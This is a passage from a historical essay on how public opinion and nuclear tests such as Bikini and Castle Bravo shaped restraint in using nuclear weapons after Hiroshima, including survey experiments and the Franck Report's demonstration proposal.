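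The public still knew little about burns and almost nothing about radiation when these polls were taken. The polls are therefore not a fair test of the Franck committee's prediction that Americans might reject atomic attack once they knew what it did, though the results appear to count against it.

People could also approve of the bombings without wanting another. The National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* cites an October 1945 poll in which nearly 70 percent believed that atomic weapons should never be used again. The museum does not give the wording of the question, which can greatly affect the result. Still, it is plausible that people held both views, since Truman himself kept defending Hiroshima while growing more reluctant to use the bomb again.

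### A year without the details

The delay was partly deliberate, because officials feared an outcry that would make the bomb unusable. *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?* (Koch and Wells, 2019) reports that General Groves told a Senate committee in November 1945 that radiation was a pleasant way to die. The occupation authorities in Japan censored material about the bombing, and according to the Pulitzer Center, the authorities took years to acknowledge the bomb's long-term effects. Groves and his colleagues evidently thought that injuries people could picture would reduce support for the bomb more than a large number of deaths would, but this was a guess, as the scientists' view had been in June.

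In the summer of 1946 a committee of social scientists had researchers interview Americans at length about the bomb. Eberhart (1947) reported that 98 percent had heard of it, including people who had never heard of the United Nations, and that few doubted its power. Yet half said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Only about one in seven of the unworried said one reason was that the bomb posed no threat. The others mostly said that they were busy, that worrying would not help, or that they could leave the worrying to the government. A few took comfort that "you wouldn't even know it if one hit".

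These interviews also bear on Arthur Compton's argument that only an attack could impress the world with the need for national sacrifices. A year after the attack, Americans overwhelmingly opposed giving the United Nations control of the bomb. Most opponents had just told the interviewer that other countries would be able to build one fairly soon. Many thought the proposal meant handing the secret to foreigners, and a third of the public could not say what the United Nations was for. Americans had the only bombs, so they had the least reason to feel threatened, and people elsewhere may have answered differently. But the Americans interviewed knew about Hiroshima and respected the weapon, and they still rejected the sacrifice that international control required.

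### Hersey's six survivors

John Hersey, a war reporter and novelist, spent three weeks in May 1946 interviewing survivors for *The New Yorker*, which devoted its entire 31 August issue to his article "Hiroshima". Earlier reporters had described the ruins and reported the numbers of dead and wounded. Hersey followed six people through the day of the attack and the months after it: a young clerk, a widow with small children, a Methodist pastor, a German priest and two doctors. The National WWII Museum's *The Legacy of John Hersey’s “Hiroshima”* describes his plain accounts of infected burns and of people who had no visible wound and then fell ill. Doctors told such patients they would be home in two weeks, but told the families that the patients would die. American readers could now compare these accounts with what Groves had told the Senate.

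All 300,000 copies of the issue sold out almost immediately, and a book followed in November. According to Aphelis, a website that has traced the article's publication, the article was also read on the radio in four parts and reprinted in some fifty newspapers, and Albert Einstein ordered a thousand copies.

Readers' letters show what the article added to the news of the year before. Literary Hub's *The New Yorker Article Heard Round the World* quotes a college student who wrote, "I had never thought of the people in the bombed cities as individuals." A young scientist from the Manhattan Project said that he wept as he read, and was ashamed to remember the champagne dinner on the night of the bombing. News of the deaths had not changed his mind, but the description of six survivors did. His letter also contradicts Hershberg, since at least some of the project's scientists celebrated after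 Hiroshima.

People who write to a magazine are seldom typical of its readers, let alone of the country, and Eberhart's interviews took place too early to show any effect on the wider public. The government also responded five months after Hersey's article, when *Harper's* published Stimson's defense of the bombing. According to Mother Jones, that defense has probably had the greater lasting influence on American opinion and nuclear policy. Hersey clearly moved many of his readers, but there is little sign that he changed what the government was prepared to do with the bomb.

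### Survivors' testimony and the decline in approval

By the end of 1945, about 140,000 people had died in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki (Toki, 2025, *Survivors’ voices 80 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki sound a warning*). Many survivors, known in Japanese as hibakusha, said nothing in public for most of their lives. They hid their experiences to protect themselves and their families from severe stigma, according to Daily Sabah's *8 decades on, Hiroshima survivors break silence amid nuclear fears* (2025). Others campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons and to get compensation from the Japanese state. The survivors' national organization, Nihon Hidankyo, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024.

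By then, nuclear weapons had gone unused in war for 79 years. Most survivors had not yet given their testimony when Truman held back from using the bomb in Korea, or when Dulles gave up in 1957 on making it respectable, so that testimony cannot explain either decision. It may have helped to keep the norm alive since, but if so, that help is declining as the survivors die. Swissinfo reports that fewer than 100,000 hibakusha remain and that their average age is above 86. In a Japanese Red Cross survey of 1,200 people, fewer than half of the teenagers had heard a firsthand account of the war. In a 2025 Kyodo news agency survey of survivors that drew 1,532 replies, more than two thirds thought the use of nuclear weapons had become more likely, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of 80th Anniversary of Atomic Bombing... 70% of Japanese Survivors Warn* (2025).

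American approval of the bombings fell over the same decades, to 57 percent in 2005. In a 2025 Pew survey, 35 percent of Americans thought the bombings justified, 31 percent did not, and 33 percent were not sure, as Mahoning Matters reports. Pew had found 56 percent thought them justified in 2015, but Beyond Nuclear's *Americans still justify Hiroshima/Nagaski bombings* notes that the older survey offered no "not sure" answer. Some of the apparent fall since then therefore comes from giving unsure respondents that option.

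Adults under 30 were the most critical, with 44 percent against the bombings and 27 percent in favor. Growing knowledge of the victims could explain this, but so could fading memories of the war, because people who don't remember Pearl Harbor and know Japan as an ally have less reason to support the bombings.

Sagan and Sinclair doubt that the decline goes very deep. In June 2024 they asked 2,000 Americans the 1945 Roper question, and 36.7 percent rejected any use of the bomb, up from 4.3 percent in 1945 and 14.4 percent when the question was repeated in 2015. They then reminded those who rejected using the bomb that Japan had refused to surrender, and asked what the United States should do. Only 45.8 percent would have ended the war and let Japan keep its government. About 19 percent switched to supporting a demonstration, and 10.5 percent to more conventional bombing of cities.

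Another 20.9 percent of the sample had chosen a demonstration at the start. When Sagan and Sinclair told these respondents that the demonstration had failed to bring surrender, 82 percent of them accepted attacks on cities, mostly with one atomic bomb and a second only if necessary. After all the follow-up questions, 41.3 percent of the sample were willing to drop an atomic bomb on a city, and more than a quarter did not know what they wanted.

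The follow-up questions pushed respondents only toward supporting the bombing, since each added another Japanese refusal. Those who already favored it were shown nothing that might change their minds, such as a page of Hersey. Still, the answers show that many people who disapprove of Hiroshima object to a choice they think was avoidable. About 16 percent of respondents gave isolationist reasons, saying for example that America should keep out of other countries' business, which has little to do with the victims.

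### Imaginary wars

Since 2013 political scientists have tried to measure attitudes to future nuclear use with survey experiments, giving randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a story and comparing their answers. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and that their willingness to use them rose dramatically when the weapons were better than conventional ones at destroying an important target. Opponents of use seemed mainly to fear a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies. This is a worry about future American victims, and someone who had never heard of Hiroshima could share it, so long as nobody had yet set the precedent.

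Two of the three, Sagan and Valentino, then built a modern version of Truman's choice. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a news story in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war (Stanford News, 2017). The president can either send troops to march on Tehran, with the loss of 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Sagan told a Harvard audience that 60 percent supported the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost 60 percent when it would kill two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) concluded that Americans had developed no moral taboo against using nuclear weapons or killing noncombatants. They added that public opinion was unlikely to be "a serious constraint" on a president at war (quoted in Freeman Spogli Institute, *U.S. public opinion on nuclear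 war*).

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger set of experiments that used the same story but varied the numbers. The fourteen online surveys, run in the autumn of 2024, included 2,957 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Every participant read that the United States would win the ground war even without using the bomb. In most versions, American troops would die before the victory unless the president used the bomb, and the number of deaths ranged from 100 to 40,000. One version gave no number and mentioned only political tension at home.

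| American troops who would die in the ground war | Prefer a nuclear strike that kills 100,000 civilians | Prefer a nuclear strike that kills 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |
| All versions together | 31.6% | 27.6% |

A twentyfold increase in civilian deaths lowered support for using the bomb by only four percentage points overall, and made almost no difference when fewer than 8,000 Americans were at risk. Even with 100 American lives at stake, more than a fifth of respondents preferred the bomb.

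These levels are lower than the 60 percent of 2015, perhaps partly because the question changed. The 60 percent approved of a decision to use the bomb, whereas the later surveys asked people what they would choose themselves. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022) notes that Americans are more willing to support a nuclear attack when it is the president's decision. The 2024 volunteers were also well educated and took surveys for pay.

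Hiroshima had already happened when people answered, and the story they were given was modeled on it. If knowing that an atomic bomb had killed a city's people were enough to make another attack unthinkable, we would expect far fewer of them to have chosen one.

Foreign opinion seems less opposed to nuclear attacks than Dulles would have expected. Schwartz (2024) quotes an old American warning that many people would doubt the justice of a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, and that the share would be larger in Western Europe than in the United States. But in his experiments, summarized in Lawfare, people supported a nuclear attack by an allied or partner country as readily as one by their own government, at rates between 37 and 54 percent. None of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons, which probably raised support.

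### Numbers and people

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* attributes the weak response to two million deaths to psychic numbing, the tendency of feeling not to keep pace with the number of victims. People judge by emotion, and the emotional difference between one death and two is much larger than that between 100,000 and 100,001. The effect also applies to deaths on one's own side. Respondents were less willing to use the bomb to cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than from 8,000 to none, though either would save 8,000 soldiers.

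If this is right, the size of the death toll at Hiroshima probably added little to the public's horror. People who hardly distinguish 100,000 deaths from two million would perhaps have reacted about as strongly to a few thousand, or to a few dozen whose names they knew. Hersey moved his readers by describing six people, all of them survivors. This weakens Compton's case for attacking a whole city, but it does not show that a demonstration with no victims would have worked.

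A high death toll can also make a less deadly attack easier to accept. Later in the same surveys, the researchers let everyone choose between the ground war and either bomb. Among those who had at first seen only the bomb that killed two million, support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. The increase came from 169 people who had preferred the ground war and now chose the smaller bomb. One of them said it was "kind of like a bargain". Someone arguing for the use of a small warhead could cite the deaths at Hiroshima in the same way, to make the expected toll seem low.

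In a 2018 study with the polling firm YouGov, Koch and Wells tested the effect of descriptions instead of numbers. They asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a country trying to build nuclear weapons. Some respondents read nothing about the aftermath, some read what each kind of strike would do to buildings and the environment, and some read what it would do to civilians.

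| | No description | Description of harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the nuclear strike | 22% | 14% |
| Would approve if the president ordered it | 67% | 35% |

A few paragraphs about injured people cut preference for the bomb by about a third and approval by almost half. People who read them also felt more sympathy for the potential victims. One person who had chosen the bomb wrote that it would spare people from lingering after a cruise missile attack. Eberhart's interviewers heard the same belief in a quick death in 1946. The description may have had much of its effect by correcting this belief.

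People in the experiment could easily act on their sympathy, because they could choose conventional bombs instead of the nuclear strike and no American soldiers would die as a result. The same paragraphs might have much less effect if refusing the strike meant losing 20,000 troops. Koch and Wells also mention no later interviews, so the effect could have lasted for years or only a few days.

Descriptions of suffering will not restrain someone who thinks the victims deserve it. In the 2024 surveys, the researchers counted how many of eight harsh attitudes each person held, such as support for the death penalty or agreement that some people deserve to suffer. People who held five or more were almost five times as likely to choose the bomb as people who held one or none. Over 40 percent of those who held five or more would have killed 100,000 civilians, or two million, to save 100 soldiers.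 In the autumn of 1945, almost a quarter of Americans had wanted more atomic bombs dropped on Japan, and photographs of burned children might not have changed many of their minds.

Some of the aversion to nuclear weapons does not depend on how many people they kill. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes an experiment in which Americans compared strikes that differed in weapon, casualties and chance of success. They preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians, even when those strikes were somewhat less likely to succeed. But when casualties and chance of success were equal, they still ranked nuclear weapons last, just below biological and chemical ones. Hiroshima may well have contributed to that ranking, but it cannot explain why biological weapons came second to last. Few Americans could name a place where anyone has used biological weapons,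 so the public can evidently develop a strong aversion to a weapon without a famous massacre.

### What a survey cannot reproduce

All of this evidence comes from people reading about hypothetical wars. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such stories lack real political stakes and context. They ran their own experiment before the 2016 presidential election, using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons, and found stronger norms than the hypothetical wars had suggested. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, published in *International Organization*, calls the survey evidence impressive but contested and criticizes the theory behind it. People also give stricter answers when asked about a rule. In a UMass Amherst survey, 83 percent said that a nuclear strike on a populated civilian area should never be legal. Many of them might make an exception after reading about 20,000 soldiers who would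 otherwise die, but a president would have to argue for that exception publicly, against opponents.

The objection that a paragraph on a screen is a feeble substitute for a ruined city matters even more for the effect of the victims, since one could argue that a demonstration would have been just as feeble. But the first year after Hiroshima is evidence against the claim that only real destruction could have changed how people felt. The destruction was real and everyone had heard of it, yet 85 percent approved of the bombing and most people did not worry. The Manhattan Project scientist drank champagne at the news and wept over the article. Real deaths without description moved the public less than one would expect, and descriptions of hypothetical victims moved Koch and Wells's respondents more.

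Those respondents had heard of Hiroshima, however, and no experiment can find a group of adults who have not. The paragraphs may have worked by reminding people of what they already half knew. The paragraphs also drew on knowledge of the bomb's effects on the body, much of it learned from patients in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. After a bloodless demonstration, doctors would have had to infer those effects from burns, accidents and animal experiments, and a writer would have had to imagine people like the clerk and the pastor.

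Without victims, the public would also have had to take physicists' predictions about radiation on trust. Groves told senators that radiation was a pleasant way to die, even though people in Japan had died of it in agony, and survivors' accounts showed that he was wrong. If the bomb had killed nobody, critics could have answered the same claim only with predictions, which the general's own experts could have disputed for years.

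## What nuclear tests did for restraint

Nuclear-armed countries have set off 2,056 test explosions since July 1945, by the count in *Environmental impacts of underground nuclear weapons testing*. Foreign officials and reporters watched some of them, and those tests are the closest historical parallel to the demonstration that Franck's committee proposed. They can't show clearly how people would have reacted to that demonstration, because everybody who watched a test after August 1945 already knew what such a bomb had done to Hiroshima. That knowledge may have frightened some witnesses and made the test seem minor to others by comparison.

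### Foreign witnesses at Bikini

The closest match to a bloodless demonstration came within a year of the war's end. In July 1946 the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in Operation Crossroads. The Navy wanted to learn what the bomb would do to ships. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also decided early on to publicize the tests and admit the foreign press, according to the National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads*. The government invited two observers from each of the eleven other countries on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which was then discussing international control. The National Park Service calls the tests "a major demonstration of the power of the bomb", but they differed from the Franck Report's plan in several ways.

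| | Franck Report's plan | Bikini, 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier atomic attacks | None | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Witnesses | Representatives of all United Nations | 22 observers from 11 countries and more than 160 correspondents |
| Place | A desert or barren island | A lagoon whose 167 inhabitants the Navy had moved away |
| Purpose | To win trust for international control | To measure damage to ships |
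| American offer | To renounce the bomb and join in supervising it | To give up the bomb once controls were working, and to keep making bombs until then |

The Bikini tests could therefore show whether an explosion impressed foreign witnesses, but not whether they would have trusted a country that had demonstrated the bomb instead of using it. Some of the people best able to judge the bomb also stayed away. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie had denounced the tests before he learned that foreigners could attend, according to an American memorandum published by the National Security Archive. He was then invited, but thought three months was too long for the trip.

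William Parsons, who had predicted in 1944 that witnesses to a desert explosion would feel "intense disappointment", was by now an admiral and helped to run the tests. The first test, Able, seemed to prove him right. On the morning of 1 July a bomber dropped a weapon of the Nagasaki type over a fleet of anchored warships. Time magazine reported that Simon Alexandrov, one of the two Soviet observers, pointed at the cloud, shrugged and said "Not so much". Many correspondents agreed. Mitchel (1946), in *Operation Crossroads*, complained that the correspondents had turned the bomb from a terrifying myth into a practical joke, "like an exploding cigar". Mitchel had worked on the task force's press staff and was defending its work, but other accounts confirm that the press was disappointed.

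The task force had placed most of its audience too far away to feel much of the explosion. The press ship was at least 18 miles (29 kilometers) away. Conant had watched the New Mexico test from much closer, before dawn, and thought the world was ending. Colonel Lyle Seeman, one of General Groves's aides, watched Able from 20 miles away in bright sunshine and could barely feel the heat and blast. But to a man on a ship ten miles away, the heat felt like the rush from an open oven door.

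Warships were also a poor target for showing what the bomb could do. The Federation of American Scientists had warned that the bomb would totally destroy only about a square mile, which might hold just one or two ships. Oppenheimer had written to Truman that the tests addressed a "trivial" problem, because the weapon was overwhelmingly effective against cities. The bomb then missed its aiming point by 1,500 to 2,000 feet. Five ships sank and some 40 were damaged.

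Correspondents who toured the fleet about a day later saw wrecked decks and twisted metal near the center. Mitchel thought it was easy to imagine what would have happened to the crews. But many reporters had already filed their stories and did not correct them. Two radio correspondents 240 miles away had also wrongly announced that the bomb had exploded a mile and a half too high. The tour supports the view that witnesses needed time to walk around the site, as they could have done after a demonstration at a forest near Tokyo. It also shows that a later inspection may achieve little once the first headlines are out.

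Hiroshima may have made the disappointment worse. Hanson Baldwin of *The New York Times* blamed a "crazily exaggerated build-up", and some people had predicted tidal waves. Readers who knew that one bomb had destroyed a city could easily expect another to make a fleet disappear. Observers in the summer of 1945 would not have expected this, so the same explosion might have impressed them more. But they would also have had no destroyed city to help them understand what the wrecked decks meant.

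The American public's opinion of the bomb changed less than the press's. Able reduced the excitement about the bomb but did not change what most people believed about its power. Researchers interviewed people in June and again in August 1946, and Eberhart reported that many were surprised more ships had not sunk but still thought the bomb was unlike any other weapon. Only a third remembered seeing any film of it. Those who had seen one tended to say that films gave them the best idea of the bomb's destructiveness, though they had learned most of what they knew from other sources.

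### A lagoon full of radiation

The second test, Baker, was far more alarming, but about half as many correspondents came to see it. On 25 July the task force exploded a bomb under the lagoon and threw a column of about a million tons of water more than a mile high. The water fell back onto the ships and left them dangerously radioactive. The scientists and officers evaluating the tests wrote in a secret message, since published by the National Security Archive, that the ships had become "radioactive stoves" that would have burned everyone aboard. All the pigs on the target ships died within a month.

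Meanwhile, thousands of sailors were trying to scrub the ships clean. Stafford Warren, the doctor in charge of radiation safety, kept urging the commander, Admiral William Blandy, to stop the work. Blandy and his officers did not understand how a deck that looked spotless could hurt anyone. On 10 August, Warren showed him an image of a surgeonfish from the lagoon, made on a photographic plate solely by radiation from the fish's body. It showed every scale and a bright glow in the gut, where the fish had absorbed contaminated food (Jacobs, 2022, *Learning the Wrong Lessons from Hiroshima*). Blandy gave in and ordered the work to stop.

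It took a persistent adviser and a picture that made an invisible danger obvious to change Blandy's mind, but no sailor had to die. Stopping the work, however, meant losing only some damaged ships, and the men at risk were his own. Governments considering whether to give up the bomb had much more to lose, and the people in danger were mostly foreigners.

The public learned little of this at the time. Correspondents could write what they liked, but the military kept the measurements secret, and Jacobs thinks the spectacular pictures helped to hide what happened afterward. The secret lasted until 1948, when David Bradley, a doctor who had monitored radiation at Bikini, published the best-seller *No Place to Hide*. The authorities then tried to calm people down, and History Matters' *I'm Not Afraid of the A-Bomb* takes its title from an Army captain's attempt to do so. The Franck Report had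 assumed that foreign witnesses would understand what they saw, but at Bikini they saw the explosion while the Americans withheld the findings that would have frightened them most.

The people who did have the findings did not favor restraint, although they understood the tests better than almost anyone and also knew about the dead of Hiroshima. The Joint Chiefs' evaluation board finished its report in 1947 under Karl Compton, who had sat on the Interim Committee. The board warned that atomic and other such weapons could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface". It then recommended that America stay ahead in atomic weapons and that Congress let the president strike first at a country preparing an atomic attack. According to Jacobs, the board also saw a military use for fallout, the radioactive material that an explosion scatters, because survivors who did not know whether they were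 contaminated would panic.

### The tests and the talks on control

The military had planned the Able test for 15 May 1946, but Truman postponed it until July because it conflicted with the talks at the United Nations. Senator Scott Lucas warned that a "grandiose display of atomic power" would increase tensions. Conant thought the Russians were more likely to agree to control if America stayed strong and kept making bombs. Able took place about two weeks after Bernard Baruch presented the American plan, which called for swift punishment of violators. Arjun's Science and Democracy Blog treats the tests as a preview of that punishment.

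The Soviet observers told Americans on their ship that they would not accept Baruch's plan because it left the United States too powerful. When someone reminded them that the Americans had promised to destroy their bombs, they answered, "But we don't believe you." Alexandrov said that the test was meant "to frighten the Soviets", that they were "not afraid", and that Soviet planes could easily bomb American cities. He was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project and was talking to a rival, so he was unlikely to admit fear. But Franck's committee had predicted the distrust that the observers expressed.

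The tests probably did not wreck the talks, because the Soviet Union had already made a counterproposal incompatible with the American plan on 19 June, 12 days before Able. There is also no sign that the tests helped. The State Department rushed a film of Baker to a peace conference in Paris, where some 150 people watched it in silence. Time noted that they were minor functionaries and military attachés. The more senior delegates were too busy. A Belgrade newspaper accused the Americans of atomic diplomacy. Back in San Francisco, Alexandrov told reporters that the Soviet Union was preparing its own test and would very likely invite members of the United Nations, but it held that test in secret in 1949.

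The New Zealand Listener's editorial *A Bomb Falls* (1946) was the most skeptical about what such displays could do. It said that Bikini had only added to "the noise of our fear" and strengthened the case of those who doubted that fear led to wisdom. Without an acceptable agreement, fear gave governments several reasons to build bombs and no particular reason to hold back.

### The hydrogen bomb and Castle Bravo

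The hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off the fusion of hydrogen, and it can be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody has ever used one in war, yet the nuclear taboo covers it too. If people shunned a weapon only after it had killed a city's people, we would not expect the taboo to cover the hydrogen bomb.

The atomic bomb's reputation carried over to the hydrogen bomb. In 1948, four years before the first hydrogen bomb existed, a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include any future weapon with comparable destructive effects. But the hydrogen bomb tests also gave people new reasons to fear the weapon. The physicist Hans Bethe argued against holding the first test (Wellerstein, 2012, *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*), but the United States went ahead in November 1952. Burr and Kimball (2015), in *Seven decades after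 Hiroshima, is there still a nuclear taboo?*, write that the casualties in Japan and later the hydrogen bomb tests led Truman to regard both weapons as a last resort. About two months after the 1952 test, he warned Congress that atomic war was no policy for rational men.

Tannenwald adds that hydrogen bombs made it harder to imagine any sensible use for the largest weapons, since they violated every traditional idea of proportion in war. No one had to be killed to show this, because anyone could compare the size of the explosion with a map. But it did not discredit small battlefield weapons, which the Eisenhower administration was then trying to make respectable.

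The test that most roused the public was an accident. On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on an islet at Bikini. Its designers expected the equivalent of about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. The explosion vaporized some ten million tons of sand, coral and water, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024), and the radioactive cloud drifted over inhabited islands. The Americans did not evacuate the people of Rongelap, about 150 kilometers away, for two days. By later estimates, their average dose matched that of people 2.4 kilometers from the center of the Hiroshima explosion. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* estimates that the test overexposed 665 islanders.

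American officials announced a "routine atomic test" and said they had moved some people as a precaution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*. They might have kept the secret if a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, had not been some 80 miles from the explosion, 14 miles outside the zone the Navy had declared dangerous. Its crew had received no warning. The story became public in mid-March, when the 23 men came home with radiation sickness. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Brookings attributes his death to acute radiation poisoning, while the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) says he died of liver ailments that radiation may have made worse.

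Bravo is therefore evidence of the large effect a small amount of real harm can have, not of what a bloodless demonstration could do. The Japanese feared that their tuna was radioactive. At a press conference on 31 March, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, tried to reassure Americans but alarmed them by saying that a hydrogen bomb could "take out" any city. Within weeks of the test, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing, and the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to end tests in their islands. On 30 April the Joint Chiefs rejected a moratorium, arguing that the political benefits would be fleeting and the military disadvantages far-reaching.

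The islanders suffered more than the fishermen as a group, yet the fishermen got most of the attention. The fishermen had come home to a country with a free press and its own doctors, while the islanders lived under American administration. As with Hersey's article, the effect of the harm depended on who could describe it. The United States also compensated Japan sooner, paying it $2 million in January 1955 and giving Kuboyama's widow about $2,800, while the islanders whom Bravo had exposed received nothing until the mid-1960s.

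The size of the explosion mattered less than the contamination it caused. In October 1961 the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever, more than three times as powerful as Bravo. Its fireball never touched the ground, so it caused far less contamination. Bravo is still the test that Japan's peace movement commemorates each year. *The lesson from the criminal Bravo “test”* (Gerson, 2024) describes the commemoration as one of the movement's two anchor events.

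### From fallout to the test ban

By July 1953 scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bone and can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. After the Bravo test, people far from any test site began to see the bomb as a danger already present in their own food. Researchers in the Baby Tooth Survey looked for fallout in children's teeth, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* credits the survey with helping to end tests that spread fallout. In a 1957 radio broadcast, the physician Albert Schweitzer called for an end to testing. In Britain, 5,000 people came to a meeting of the new Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in February 1958.

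Tannenwald thinks one of the movement's main achievements was to get people to stop seeing the bomb mainly as a very large explosive and start seeing it as more like a chemical or biological weapon, as Franck's committee had hoped. In the mid-1950s, American polls began to show a majority against using nuclear weapons first. In 1955, American intelligence analysts reported growing public pressure on governments to make sure nobody used nuclear weapons in war.

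In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended their nuclear tests. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed, but in 1963 the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It was the first treaty to ban the testing of a weapon. Both fallout and the Cuban missile crisis had pushed the superpowers to negotiate.

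The treaty did much more to limit fallout than to limit weapons. It allowed underground tests, which make up about three quarters of all nuclear tests, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). The United States went on testing until 1992 and the Soviet Union until 1990. France did not sign and tested until 1996. Citizens had objected most strongly to fallout in the air and milk, and governments stopped most of it while continuing to improve their bombs. The movement had also asked for an end to the arms race, but it had much less success with that danger, which could not be detected in children's teeth as fallout could.

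The fallout scare's effect on the use of nuclear weapons is harder to measure. In August 1958, Eisenhower responded to enthusiastic reports of recent tests with a remark about the power of world opinion. That year he also wrote to the British foreign secretary that anyone who used nuclear weapons would "cross a completely different line". But Dulles had complained about a taboo in October 1953, before Bravo and the mass protests, so the fallout scare must have strengthened an existing inhibition.

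### How much the tests owed to Hiroshima

A Korean War memorandum suggests one source of that earlier inhibition. In November 1950, two years before the first hydrogen bomb test, the State Department planner John Emmerson warned against using atomic weapons on China, predicting revulsion throughout Asia "should the next atomic bomb be dropped on an Asiatic population". His argument depended on the first bombs having killed Japanese civilians, because tests on empty islands would not have given Asians the same reason to suspect that Americans reserved the weapon for them.

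The 1945 bombings also strongly shaped Japan's response to Bravo. Twenty-three sick fishermen would have caused an outcry in any country, but these men came from the only one that had suffered atomic attacks, and they had the same illness that had killed people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The embassy in Tokyo asked whether any of the crew had communist connections, and the Japanese government found none.

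The protests in America and Britain, where parents feared for their own children, depended less on Hiroshima. The evidence on fallout also came largely from the tests rather than the bombed cities, partly through a secret American program that collected bones and children's teeth from around the world. According to Jacobs, American researchers in Hiroshima and Nagasaki studied the burst of radiation from the explosion and ignored people who had swallowed or breathed in fallout. A public that had never heard of Hiroshima could still have objected to radioactive milk, though it might have found the doctors' warnings easier to dismiss.

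Explosions that hurt nobody in the audience could also become entertainment, and a viewer could be awed by one and still want more bombs. A photograph in National Geographic shows hotel guests in Las Vegas at a swimming pool, with a mushroom cloud rising about 65 miles away. In 1956 the reporter William Laurence, who had watched the bombing of Nagasaki from the air, saw a hydrogen bomb explode over the Pacific. Undark quotes him as writing that he was "awestruck" by a "supersun" and watched its many-colored cloud for nearly an hour.

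The journalist Walter Pincus writes that people seem to have forgotten what one nuclear weapon can do, and that atmospheric testing could at least remind them. But the people he says never forgot, the Marshall Islanders and the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, had all been harmed by a test.

The tests that led to a treaty did so mainly because they contaminated people or their food, and a responsible government would have designed its demonstration to avoid that. This is a serious difficulty for the Franck Report's plan. A clean explosion high over an island, with the witnesses at a safe distance, would have looked more like Able than like Bravo. It could have worked better than Able if the witnesses had been closer, walked through the wreckage and seen all the measurements. Even then, it would have depended on experts to explain the danger and on governments to believe them.

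The arms race would probably have gone ahead even after a demonstration, and governments would then have tested larger and larger bombs. One of these tests could have gone wrong as Bravo did, and the public could have come to fear nuclear weapons without the destruction of a city. But Bravo took place in 1954, after American leaders had already had to decide whether to use the bomb again in the Korean War.

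## Whether sparing the cities would have set a precedent or only postponed the first use

When the Korean War began in June 1950, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and the United States was building a large stockpile. If the bomb had killed nobody by then, the first attack on people might have come in Korea or China, with many more bombs available and a second nuclear power involved. In that case, sparing Hiroshima would only have postponed the first use and perhaps made it worse. But if the United States had demonstrated the bomb to the world in 1945 and then declined to use it, it might have set a precedent that was hard to break five years later.

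### Judging a history that did not happen

Some alternative histories of 1945 deserve more belief than others, even though none can be tested. A credible one changes as little as possible, fits what we know about the people and equipment of the time, and reaches its outcome through steps that a reader can check. Each added step makes the outcome less likely, so five steps that are each 80 percent likely lead to an outcome that is only about 33 percent likely.

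In *Hiroshima and Nuclear Counterfactuals*, published by Genealogies of Modernity, the political scientist Andrew Latham imagines that the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised President Truman in February 1945 not to use the bomb. Truman agrees and promises that Japan can keep its emperor, and Japan surrenders without an atomic attack. Roosevelt was still president that February, and Latham has Japan sign the surrender ten days before the emperor announces it, but these errors are easy to fix. The bigger problem is that he changes both the military plan and the peace terms, so a reader can't tell which change brought the surrender.

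A different report from the Scientific Panel is probably the smallest change that could have produced a demonstration. Lawrence had already raised the idea in May. If he had written a dissent on 16 June, Stimson might have taken both opinions to Truman, who never heard of the option. The supply of bombs would have allowed a demonstration.

On his blog Restricted Data, Wellerstein doubts that a demonstration was ever really possible, because it would have forced American leaders to decide early whether the bomb was a suitable weapon of war. Truman and Byrnes were also unlikely to invite Soviet officers to watch the explosion, since they hoped the bomb would end the war before the Soviet Union could join it. They left Stalin out of the Potsdam Declaration, the Allied ultimatum to Japan of 26 July, and Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, argues that they would not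 have considered asking him to sign. For such a demonstration to happen, American leaders would already have had to be more troubled by the weapon or more trusting of Stalin, and some of the later restraint would have come from those attitudes rather than from the explosion.

### What moved Japan's leaders

Whether a demonstration could have spared the cities depends partly on why Japan surrendered. The decision lay with the six members of the Supreme War Council, who had to agree before they could bring a policy to the emperor, and they were divided. The historians Sadao Asada and Richard Frank think Hiroshima did more than the Soviet attack to break the deadlock, while Hasegawa thinks the Soviet attack did more.

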